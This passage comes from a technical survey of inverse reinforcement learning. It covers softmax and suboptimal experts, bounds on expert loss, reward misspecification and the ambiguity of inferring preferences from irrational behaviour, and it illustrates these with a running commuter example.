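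An agent need not appear in every state if others do, but a crowd of visitors isn't enough. If only thrifty commuters ever use the bus stop, an observer learns how price affects choices there and nothing about how crowding does. The theorem expresses this through a coverage constant $c_0$, which is positive only if the data would expose every error that the shared patterns allow. The error in the log-odds is then at most of order

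$$\frac{1}{c_0}\sqrt{\frac{k\,\nu\,\log(N+SA)}{n}}$$

for $N$ agents and enough data, where $\nu$ depends on how evenly the records spread over agents and states. Bounds on the loss in a new environment follow. When Tran and colleagues deleted the observations that mattered most for one pattern, the errors grew mainly along that pattern, and deleting equally many others had less effect.

The log-odds must stay within fixed limits, so rare actions now worsen the error bound through its constants. The theory also assumes that the transition probabilities are known and the reward is calculated exactly. The experiments instead use a faster approximation that computes one reward per pattern rather than one per agent. In three simulated domains with 128 agents, its correlation with the true reward in states an agent had never visited was 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78, compared with 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 for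 GenPQR fitted to each agent separately.

### Can every action of a softmax expert be the best one?

*BiCQL-ML* models the expert as a softmax policy, which gives every action positive probability. The paper's lemma also conflicts with this model, because the lemma requires the expert's action to maximise the learned reward's $Q^*$ in every visited state.

If the expert takes every action in a state with positive probability, then by the lemma every action maximises the value, so all of them have the same value. A softmax expert with those values chooses uniformly at random, so the assumption and the lemma can both hold only if the expert has no preference among the actions.

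The mistake is in the proof, which sets the gradient of the log-likelihood to zero for a single observed action. That would require the action to have probability 1, which no finite values achieve under softmax. The proof concludes that $Q^*$ is equal for all actions the expert plays. But the likelihood is an average over all the expert's choices, and at its maximum, the learned policy matches the expert's action probabilities if the reward function is flexible enough.

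The expert is still optimal in a weaker sense, for the learned reward *plus* the entropy bonus, and its most frequent action has the highest soft value. At the station the commuter averages $0.73\times(-2)+0.27\times(-3)=-2.27$, which is worse than the −2 she would get by always taking the train. Adding the entropy of her choice, 0.58, gives −1.69, and no other way of choosing scores higher. The paper's abstract claims only this soft optimality.

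The algorithm also lacks a unique solution. It fits $Q$ with a penalty on the values of actions missing from the data, and that penalty equals the loss of an ordinary classifier trained on the whole dataset, including non-expert data. It then fits the reward to $Q(s,a)-\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}$. An unrestricted reward function can fit this expression for any $Q$, so only the classifier's loss restricts the result. Adding a constant to $Q$ for all actions in a state leaves that loss unchanged and gives another solution. The convergence theorem's guarantee of a single solution relies on the assumption that each round of updates brings any two candidates closer together, which is false here.

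### Rewards from a language model's logits

A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, logits look just like soft Q-values. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, start from the claim that they are soft Q-values, learned from the people who wrote the training text, and that one can read off a reward for each token:

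$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{\mathrm{logit}(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

This is the identity from the start of the section, with temperature $\alpha$. The paper adds that next-token prediction is equivalent to offline inverse reinforcement learning.

The claim is correct but weaker than it sounds, because any logits are soft Q-values for the reward this formula returns. Training on text doesn't determine that reward, since adding a constant to all the logits in one state changes $V$ without changing any probability. The rewards of individual tokens therefore depend partly on how the model happens to represent its predictions.

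The total reward over a whole response is more meaningful. With $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the intermediate values cancel. If we set the value at the end of the text to zero, the total is the log-probability of the response plus $V$ at the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt then differ in reward only by the difference in their log-probabilities under the model. Training the model on this reward with an entropy bonus at the same temperature would leave it unchanged, because it is already soft-optimal. Without the bonus, the best policy is to produce the most probable response every time.

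This reward is good only if writers choose better continuations more often. If six in ten texts repeat a popular myth at a given point and one in ten corrects it, the myth gets a reward of −0.5 and the correction gets −2.3. Chen and colleagues likewise object that such a reward measures statistical likelihood rather than sound deduction.

To fix this, they sample several answers, keep those whose final result passes a check, and add a shaping term that favours agreement with the answers kept. They report accuracy gains of 8.5% to 14.2% over rewards taken from the model alone. Shaping with a fixed potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which they present as an advantage, but this also means it couldn't remove the bias towards likely text. Their potential changes as the model trains, and a separate loss moves the model's logits towards those of the verified answers. Either could have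 a lasting effect, but the improvement more likely comes from the check on final answers, because it can reject an answer to which the model assigns high probability.

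## Experts with a known bound on their suboptimality

A softmax expert makes mistakes according to a formula the observer has to know. In other cases, the observer knows roughly how much reward an expert loses through mistakes, but not what form the mistakes take. For example, a racing team employs professionals, test drivers and juniors, and may know roughly how far the juniors fall short. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to ask whether the weaker drivers' laps can help recover the professionals' reward.

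They assume that one expert acts optimally in every state. For each of the other experts, with policy $\pi_i$, the observer knows a number $\xi_i$ such that

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_i}(s) \le \xi_i \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

### What a weaker expert adds

A feasible reward is built from a value function $V$ and penalties $\zeta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ on the actions the optimal expert doesn't take. By the performance difference lemma, a weaker expert's loss from state $s$ is the discounted total of the gaps along its own trajectory, so the condition becomes

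$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\zeta(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \pi_i\Big]\le \xi_i \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $\zeta$ is zero for the optimal expert's actions. How often the weaker expert takes each action doesn't depend on the reward. The constraint is therefore linear in $\zeta$ and easy to check.

Suppose a colleague of the commuter's has the same preferences and habits, except that he takes the taxi from the station. If the observer knows that the colleague never loses more than 12 from any state compared with acting optimally, the taxi can be at most 12 worse than the train. Since the train's reward is known to be −20, the taxi's reward lies between −32 and −20, whereas the commuter's own behaviour gave no lower limit.

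A bound of 12 is also tight enough for the reward to lead to the right choice during the train strike. If the rest of the table is correct, the agent correctly takes the taxi for any taxi reward above about −34, whereas at −300 it took the bus.

Poiani and colleagues illustrate the effect with two states. In $S_0$, the optimal expert plays $A_1$ and the other expert plays $A_2$. Both actions lead to $S_1$, where the two experts behave identically. The future is the same either way, so optimality requires $r(S_0,A_1) \ge r(S_0,A_2)$, and the second expert adds

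$$r(S_0,A_1) - r(S_0,A_2) \le \xi.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the first condition leaves a triangle that covers half of the unit square. The second cuts off the corner where $A_1$ is much better than $A_2$. This corner makes up a fraction $(1-\xi)^2$ of the triangle, which is 25% for $\xi = 0.5$ and 81% for $\xi = 0.1$.

These fractions overstate what the observer learns about preferences. When $\xi = 0.5$, the constraint excludes a reward of 1 for $A_1$ and 0 for $A_2$, but it allows 0.4 and 0, which is the same preference on a smaller scale. Shrinking any feasible reward far enough brings all its gaps below $\xi$. An upper bound on the loss therefore rules out preferences only if something else fixes the scale, as the train's known reward did for the taxi. The bound also doesn't restrict $V$, so the observer still can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping.

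A weaker expert adds no information about the reward if it behaves just like the optimal one, or if $\xi \ge 1/(1-\gamma)$, since no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it limits the gaps only for actions that it takes and the optimal expert doesn't. For a deterministic expert, each such gap is at most $\xi$. If the expert takes the action with probability $p$, the limit rises to $\xi/p$, but it is lower if the expert keeps returning to the same state. An expert that repeats one mistake at every step loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the gap, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap is at most a tenth of $\xi$.

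Poiani et al. also consider an expert known to lose *at least* $\xi$. This lower bound excludes the zero reward, which satisfies every upper bound. But they require the expert to lose at least $\xi$ in every state, so the bound doesn't fit the colleague, who loses nothing once he is home.

### The cost in samples

To learn the smaller set, Poiani and colleagues let the learner query any state and action. Each query returns a next state and one action from every expert. For accuracy $\epsilon$ in Hausdorff distance and failure probability $\delta$, there are problems on which any algorithm needs on the order of

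$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

queries, with or without the weaker experts. In the worst case, then, the additional demonstrations don't make learning any faster.

They can make it slower if the weaker experts randomise. Let $p$ now be the smallest positive probability with which any of them takes an action, and $\xi$ the largest of their bounds. When $\xi < p$, a second lower bound is of order

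$$\frac{\xi^2\, S\log(1/\delta)}{p^3\epsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the limit $\xi/p$ for one action shows where this comes from. After $n$ observations, the estimate of $p$ is off by about $\sqrt{p/n}$, which shifts the limit by about $(\xi/p^2)\sqrt{p/n}$. Bringing the shift below $\epsilon$ takes about $\xi^2/(p^3\epsilon^2)$ observations.

Uniform sampling achieves the larger of the two bounds, up to logarithmic factors, as long as $\xi \le p$. Poiani and colleagues call this the most interesting case, because a small $\xi$ shrinks the set most. The condition is also strict: if an expert takes some action one time in ten and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $\xi$ must be at most 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible value. For deterministic experts, $p = 1$ and the second bound is never the larger one, so using them requires no additional queries if $\xi \le 1$. The algorithm needs $p$ in advance, and the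 paper leaves the offline case open.

### When no expert is optimal

The optimal expert shows which action is best in each state. If the only demonstrator is the colleague who takes taxis, the observer loses this information. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues study an expert whose loss in return from the start is known to lie between $L$ and $U$. The feasible set then consists of all rewards $r$ with

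$$L \;\le\; J^*(r) - J_E(r) \;\le\; U.$$

If $L = 0$, this set contains every reward that makes the expert optimal. If $L > 0$, it contains none of them, which excludes the zero reward and the trivial reward. A positive $L$ also puts a lower bound on the reward's scale, because shrinking a reward eventually brings the expert's loss below $L$.

The colleague's true loss from the office is 9. Suppose the observer knows that it is between 5 and 12, and that every entry of the table except the taxi's is correct. The taxi's reward must then lie between about −33.3 and −25.6, which includes the true −30. With more entries unknown, the observer can't tell where the colleague goes wrong. If the table has −40 for the train and −25 for the bus, the taxi is the right choice at the station, but going to the station is a mistake that loses 9.5. That table is just as feasible as the true one, because the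 total loss alone doesn't show which decision caused it.

A yes-or-no test also treats all infeasible rewards alike. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake fails the test, and so does a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, although the first describes the choice much better. For an optimal expert, their score is the loss $J^*(r) - J_E(r)$, which is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. For a suboptimal expert, it is the distance from that loss to the interval:

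$$\mathcal{C}(r) = \min_{x\in[L,U]}\big|J^*(r)-J_E(r)-x\big|.$$

For the colleague, a taxi reward of −20 would give a loss of 0 and a score of 5, while a reward of −300 would give a loss of 252 and a score of 240. The user chooses a threshold $\Delta$ and accepts every reward that scores at most $\Delta$. Setting $\Delta = 0$ gives the old test. With a larger $\Delta$, the user also accepts rewards that don't quite fit.

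The score doesn't measure how good the other options are. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99 and the soup 1 also scores 0.01, although an agent trained on it would eat soup instead of cake. Lazzati and colleagues consider this correct, since the demonstrations contain no information about soup or cake.

The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates $J_E(r)$ by averaging the reward along the expert's trajectories and $J^*(r)$ by exploring the environment. The table gives the amounts of data that are enough to estimate every score to within $\epsilon$ for tasks of $H$ steps, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on the failure probability.

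| Task | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Grade one reward | $H^2/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Grade any reward | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
| Grade any reward, when rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features | $H^3d/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ |

The expression in the last row does not include the number of states. By contrast, learning the whole feasible set can require querying the expert at least once per state, even in linear problems and whether or not the expert is optimal.

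If every estimated score is within $\epsilon$ of the true score, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true score is within $\epsilon$ of $\Delta$. Lowering the threshold by $\epsilon$ prevents false acceptances, and raising it by $\epsilon$ prevents false rejections.

These amounts of data are the same for optimal and suboptimal experts, whatever $L$ and $U$ are. An error in the estimated loss changes its distance from an interval by at most the size of the error, so using an interval requires no additional data. Poiani and colleagues' second lower bound doesn't apply here, because grading requires only the expert's average return, not the probability of each of its actions.

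The offline version of the algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, computes the best and worst scores over all environments consistent with the data. For an optimal commuter and a reward of −5 for the untried back door, the scores are 0 and 5. A threshold of 5 therefore accepts her real preferences, which the set of certainly feasible rewards excluded. It also accepts rewards under which she actually gives up 5 every evening. The sample bounds are again the same for both kinds of expert.

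### Errors that more data cannot remove

An expert's mistakes also affect how well the learned reward transfers to other environments. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study $K$ experts who share a reward but act in different environments, and who randomise their actions as softmax experts do. If the experts are optimal, the paper's algorithm takes on the order of $K^2/\hat\epsilon^2$ steps to find, with high probability, a reward under which each expert is within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal. If two of the environments differ enough and $\hat\epsilon$ is small enough, that reward transfers to any other environment with little loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state that their results still hold for suboptimal experts, with an additional error term.

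Such a term can grow with $K$. Suppose each expert loses up to $\epsilon$ under the true reward, and the learner picks the reward with the smallest total loss across experts. The true reward has a total loss of at most $K\epsilon$, so the chosen reward does too, but a single expert may account for all of that loss. Even with unlimited data, this argument guarantees only that each expert is within $K\epsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward.

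A learner can actually incur this error, so a better proof would not remove it. A softmax expert's policy may lose $\epsilon$ under its true reward, but some other reward makes exactly this policy optimal. A learner that considers all rewards will find one like it as the data grow. An agent trained on that learned reward copies the expert and also loses $\epsilon$ under the true reward.

The loss can be much larger in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a good state, where the reward is 1 per step, and a bad state, where it is 0. In the two environments where the experts act, their actions have almost no influence on which state they reach, so the experts are also almost optimal under the reward with its sign flipped. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the flipped reward loses about 4.81 with $\gamma = 0.9$. A small loss under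 the learned reward is therefore good evidence for that reward only if the experts' actions affected which states they reached.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one where further demonstrations would most reduce the uncertainty that matters for transfer. After $n$ rounds, the transfer error is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of environments. A suboptimal expert adds an error proportional to its suboptimality, and further rounds don't reduce this added error.

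In this setting, an expert can count as suboptimal without making any mistake by her own standards. Suppose the commuter chooses with a temperature of 10, but the observer assumes 5. At the station she takes the train 73% of the time, whereas a softmax expert with a temperature of 5 would take it 88% of the time. Her average reward plus the entropy bonus at temperature 5 is about 0.41 below the maximum, and this shortfall is attributed to her even though it comes from the observer's mistake about her temperature.

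### A bound in units of an unknown reward

The main objection to the approach is that $\xi$, $L$ and $U$ all measure losses under the true reward, which the observer is trying to find. An observer who sets $\xi$ too low gets no warning. If the observer believed the colleague never loses more than 5, the taxi's true reward of −30 would drop out of the set. The observer could not detect this error from an empty set, because the zero reward satisfies every upper bound and would always remain.

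Poiani and colleagues reply that $\xi$ can be a crude overestimate, and that one can sometimes calculate it without knowing the reward. They give three formulas for rewards between 0 and 1:

| What the observer knows about the weaker expert | Bound $\xi$ |
|---|---|
| It is optimal for the same reward under different transition probabilities $P_i$ | $\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_i(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$ |
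| It is optimal for the same reward with a different discount factor $\gamma'$ | $\frac{2\lvert\gamma-\gamma'\rvert}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}$ |
| Its action probabilities differ from the optimal expert's by at most $\kappa$ in total in each state | $\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$ |

The third formula gives a bound that is too small. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays in a state, and no reward when it leaves or afterward. The optimal expert stays, and the weaker one leaves with probability 0.1 at each step, so $\kappa = 0.2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives a bound of 2, but the actual loss is about 5.3. The performance difference lemma gives a correct bound of $\kappa/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is 10 in this example.

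With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bound of 10 is useless because no policy can lose more than 10. The other two formulas already give a bound of 10 for an expert who uses a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, or for whom about 3% of the probability goes to different next states. These conservative bounds therefore help mainly when the weaker expert is almost identical to the optimal one, or when tasks are short.

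An outside measure of performance, such as a racing driver's lap times, could give a tighter bound. But the driver may also care about tyre wear or avoiding crashes, so a slow lap could be a good one. If lap time were all that mattered, the observer would already know the reward. A partial measure bounds the loss only if the observer can also bound the effect of the factors it leaves out.

Ranking experts by skill avoids the problem of units. For fixed policies, expected return is linear in the reward, so "one expert does better than another" is a linear inequality that holds on any scale. Suppose someone who knows the commuter's preferences says that the colleague who takes the taxi does better than another who goes to the bus stop and takes the bus. If the other entries of the table are known, the taxi's reward must be above about −34.4, which is exactly the condition for choosing the taxi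 over the bus during the strike. The observer doesn't need a figure for anyone's loss, but the ranking still has to come from someone who judges the experts by the reward in question.

One can also try to infer skill from the demonstrations themselves, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) does. The paper builds on an earlier imitation method that estimated each demonstrator's expertise but treated demonstrators as noisy versions of an expert. This approach removes the need for a bound in advance, but it requires a model that separates what a demonstrator wants from how the demonstrator errs.

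## Experts whose errors are unknown or systematic

Suppose the commuter takes a taxi one evening in fifty because she is distracted. The taxi is worse than the train by 10, so her average loss from these slips is 0.2 each time she is at the station, and they raise the mean expert gap by only 0.018. An observer who relies on her most frequent choice still learns that the train is best.

A systematic error recurs whenever the expert is in the same state, so it looks the same as a preference. More demonstrations only make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

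### A commuter who doesn't look ahead

Suppose the commuter's original table stays the same, but she plans with a discount factor of 0.2 instead of 0.9. The station is then worth $-10+0.2\times(-20)=-14$ to her and the bus stop $-5+0.2\times(-40)=-13$, so she takes the bus every evening. With a discount factor of 0.9, the station is worth −28 and the bus stop −41, so the expert gap at the office is 13.

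An observer who knows every reward except the bus's and assumes that she is optimal with a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the bus route is worth at least −28, and so that the bus's reward is at least about −25.6. It is really −40. A reward table with −25 for the bus fits every evening, and the learner gap is zero. But if someone later offers her a bus or a taxi for the same trip, an agent trained on that table will pick the bus (−25) over the taxi (−30), although she would prefer the taxi.

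False beliefs have the same effect. Suppose she wrongly believes that the train runs only half the time. Trying the train and falling back on a taxi would then be worth $-20+0.45\times(-30)=-33.5$, so she goes to the station and takes a taxi every evening. An observer who knows that the trains always run infers that she likes the taxi at least as much as the train.

An observer who knows about the error can correct for it. If the observer sets the discount factor to 0.2, the bus's reward only has to be at least −45, a range that includes the true value. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, used random decision problems and a simulated car to measure how much this knowledge matters. Wrongly assuming that the simulated person was a softmax expert hurt the inference far more than switching between biases that the learner knew about. In one of the paper's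 gridworlds, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they consider. A learner that assumes a softmax expert can explain this only by inferring that the nearby reward is almost as good.

### Maximising a reward or minimising its negative

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we cannot separate a person's errors from their reward using behaviour alone. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

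Every reward is part of some compatible pair, since one can always choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. One compatible pair is especially awkward. Define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi,$$

so someone who maximises $R$ behaves exactly like someone who minimises $-R$. The commuter may want to get home comfortably and be good at it, or she may want a miserable journey and be perfectly bad at getting one.

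Watching the commuter in more environments doesn't help, because the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in all of them. In this respect the problem is worse than potential shaping. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, adds that no data can change the relative probability of two such descriptions. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting what she will do, but not for an agent that acts on her behalf.

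A policy's regret is the return it gives up compared with the best policy. For any policy, the regret under $R$ and the regret under $-R$ add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable returns under $R$, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. From the office, the best return is −28 and the worst is −59. An agent that takes a taxi from the station gets −37, so its regret is 9 if the table is right and 22 if all the signs are wrong. The two regrets add up to 31, the difference between the best and worst returns. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

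A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest programme that outputs it. Any compatible pair contains enough information to compute $\pi$, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But three useless pairs take only a line or two more than $\pi$:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
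- a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The middle pair has the trivial reward again and is one of the simplest explanations of any behaviour, but the correct pair has to describe the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences.

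They argue informally that the correct pair is much more complex than the useless ones, and they state this as a conjecture. The case against using simplicity to pick the correct pair doesn't depend on it. Turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally complex in any reasonable programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which say something about what people want or how well they pursue it, and which can't come from observation. These can be quite weak. Suppose the commuter does better by her own reward than someone who chooses at random. Her choices from the office are worth −28, which is better than the random average of −41.25. If all the signs are reversed, she gets 28 and random choices get 41.25, so the assumption rules out the reversed pair. It doesn't rule out the trivial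 reward, but we can do that by assuming that her reward depends only on minutes on foot and minutes in a vehicle, which is also a modest assumption.

### How wrong the assumed model can be

Any assumed decision rule will be somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), the authors work out which mistakes each of the standard models tolerates. Let $f$ be the model the observer assumes and $g$ the way the expert really behaves, both of them functions from rewards to policies. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at some reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=g(R)$, where $R$ is the true reward. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if

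1. $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$ implies that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are close;
2. $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ implies the same, so that the model works when it is right;
3. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce;
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same function.

In the 2022 paper, two rewards count as close if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The paper also distinguishes the Boltzmann-rational expert, which applies the softmax formula to the ordinary optimal values $Q^*$, from the maximum-entropy expert, which uses the soft values from the earlier section on softmax experts.

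| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any expert that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong temperature only |

The optimal model tolerates no misspecification. If every reward it infers from an expert has the right optimal policies, then the expert was following those policies, so the model was not misspecified. Even without misspecification, the model recovers the right optimal policies only from an expert that takes all the optimal actions. It never recovers the whole ranking of policies, except in problems with one state and two actions, as Skalse and Abate add in their longer paper.

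The theorem in the Boltzmann-rational row covers slips but not systematic errors. For the person who picks the better action 95% of the time, however much is at stake, the softmax formula misjudges how much better that action is. But the learned reward still has the right optimal policies, because the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. The theorem doesn't cover the short-sighted commuter, because the action she takes most often isn't the best one.

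Changing the temperature only rescales the learned reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes, so tolerance of a wrong temperature is a weaker result than it appears. Some sensitivity to scale is unavoidable in a continuous model. If the model gave the same policy for every reward and all its scaled-down copies, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the policy unchanged, so by continuity every reward would give the same policy as the zero reward.

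### When small errors have large effects

A reward that is almost right fails these conditions, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace "the same" with "within a distance $\epsilon$". They remove shaping and scale from both rewards before measuring the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

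Each of the two softmax models is $\epsilon$-robust to exactly those experts who behave as it predicts for some other reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The optimal model is not $\epsilon$-robust to any expert once $\epsilon$ is small enough, except when there are only one state and two actions. This is because rewards with the same optimal policies can be far apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that even if a continuous model's predictions are always close to the expert's real behaviour, the model cannot guarantee a reward error of at most $\epsilon$ for any $\epsilon$ below 1. This applies to both softmax models. Suppose the commuter has a temperature of 10 and cares a hundred times less about everything in her table. She then takes the train 50.25% of the time and the taxi 49.75%. If all the signs in the table are reversed, the percentages swap. The two rewards are at distance 1, but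 her behaviour differs by only half a percentage point.

The guarantee still fails if small rewards are ruled out, because a reward can have large entries that are almost pure shaping and leave the expert nearly indifferent between actions. But this result only concerns nearly indifferent experts. If the commuter takes the train 73% of the time, an error of half a percentage point in the model barely changes the inferred reward gap between train and taxi.

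According to the theorem about the discount factor, a model that is unaffected by shaping, as all three standard models are, is not robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 if its discount factor is even slightly wrong. This holds in any environment where actions affect the next state. Shaping moves reward between an earlier step and a later one, and the discount factor determines how much the later reward must change to offset the change in the earlier one. Suppose the walk to the station has a reward of −1180, the train 1280 and the taxi 1270, with the bus route unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, the station route is worth $-1180+1152=-28$, as before. With 0.89, it is worth −40.8, while the bus route is worth −40.6. A commuter with these rewards and a discount factor of 0.89 therefore takes the bus, and an observer who assumes 0.9 gets the comparison wrong by 13.

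With her original table, she would change her route only if the discount factor fell below 0.25. The theorem relies on rewards whose large entries nearly cancel, and a single pair of rewards is enough to violate the definition of robustness. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the set of rewards to plausible ones. In the 2022 paper, they give an extreme case where only one transition has a non-zero reward. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

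A parallel theorem covers errors about where actions lead, when rewards may depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a robot that often slides diagonally on a slippery grid. They construct two rewards for its movements. Both favour going right on average while the floor is slippery, but on a dry floor one favours going right and the other favours going left.

### A bound for better-behaved cases

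*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it also begins with a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the maximum-likelihood reward is still badly wrong. This demonstrator is contrived, because it differs from the model only in tiny windows around the actions in the dataset.

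To exclude such cases, they assume that the reward has parameters $\theta$ and that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in $\theta$, with curvature at least $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter increases can't become attractive again later. If $\theta^*$ is the true value and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, then on average over datasets

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d_E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

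where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the assumed model predicts for the true reward, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average is over the states the expert visits, so errors elsewhere don't count. Since the left side is a squared error, halving the error bound takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

For a softmax expert who uses the discount factor $\gamma^*$ when the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

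$$\frac{2A\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $R_{\max}=1$, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this is 20, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. It does shrink to zero as the discount factors approach each other, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem.

The two results differ in which rewards they allow. Shaping leaves every action's probability unchanged, so the log-probability has no curvature in the direction of shaping. Strong concavity therefore excludes any set of parameters that includes shaping, including the rewards that Skalse and Abate's proof relies on. Hong and colleagues also explicitly assume that the data identify a single true $\theta$. Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions. Hong and colleagues' bound is still useful to someone who already knows the form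 of the reward and needs only the values of a few parameters.

The experiments simulated such experts. In three gridworlds, the reward at a goal was a single unknown number, and a closer waypoint had a known reward of 1. The demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or discounted future rewards too heavily. In a lunar-landing game, the unknown number was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the task. In each case, the reward error rose gradually with the divergence.

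Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal play would infer that the pad was closer to the crash site than it really was. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from near-optimal play to a policy cloned from the players, the error in the estimated position fell steadily. This is good evidence that a better model of people improves the reward estimate when one number is unknown. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the inferred reward can't be reversed or trivial when only the pad's position is unknown.

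### Getting the missing information from elsewhere

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) replaces the normative assumptions with examples in which the reward is known. It uses supervised learning to learn how behaviour relates to reward, and allows the behaviour to be suboptimal in arbitrary ways. The method therefore depends on new demonstrators making the same kinds of mistakes as those in the examples. If the examples came from commuters who plan ahead, it would infer the wrong reward for a commuter who doesn't.

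*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a softmax demonstrator with a separate level of attention for each feature. Someone teaching a robot to carry a cup may watch its speed closely but forget its tilt. If attention multiplies the feature's weight, as the inverse of the temperature does in the ordinary model, the robot can infer only their product from the demonstrations. It can't tell whether the person doesn't care about tilt or didn't think of it, so it tells the person which features remain unclear and asks for further demonstrations that address them. These help because the person's attention has changed, whereas repeating the original demonstrations would leave the same ambiguity.

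### Matching the expert without explaining it

For pure imitation, one can avoid the problem by claiming nothing about the reward. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng did this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed a reward of the form $\theta^\top\phi$, as SCIRL later did. If $\mu^\pi$ is the feature expectation of policy $\pi$ from the start, then

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)| = \big|\theta^\top(\mu^{\pi}-\mu^{\pi_E})\big| \le \|\theta\|_2\,\|\mu^{\pi}-\mu^{\pi_E}\|_2.$$

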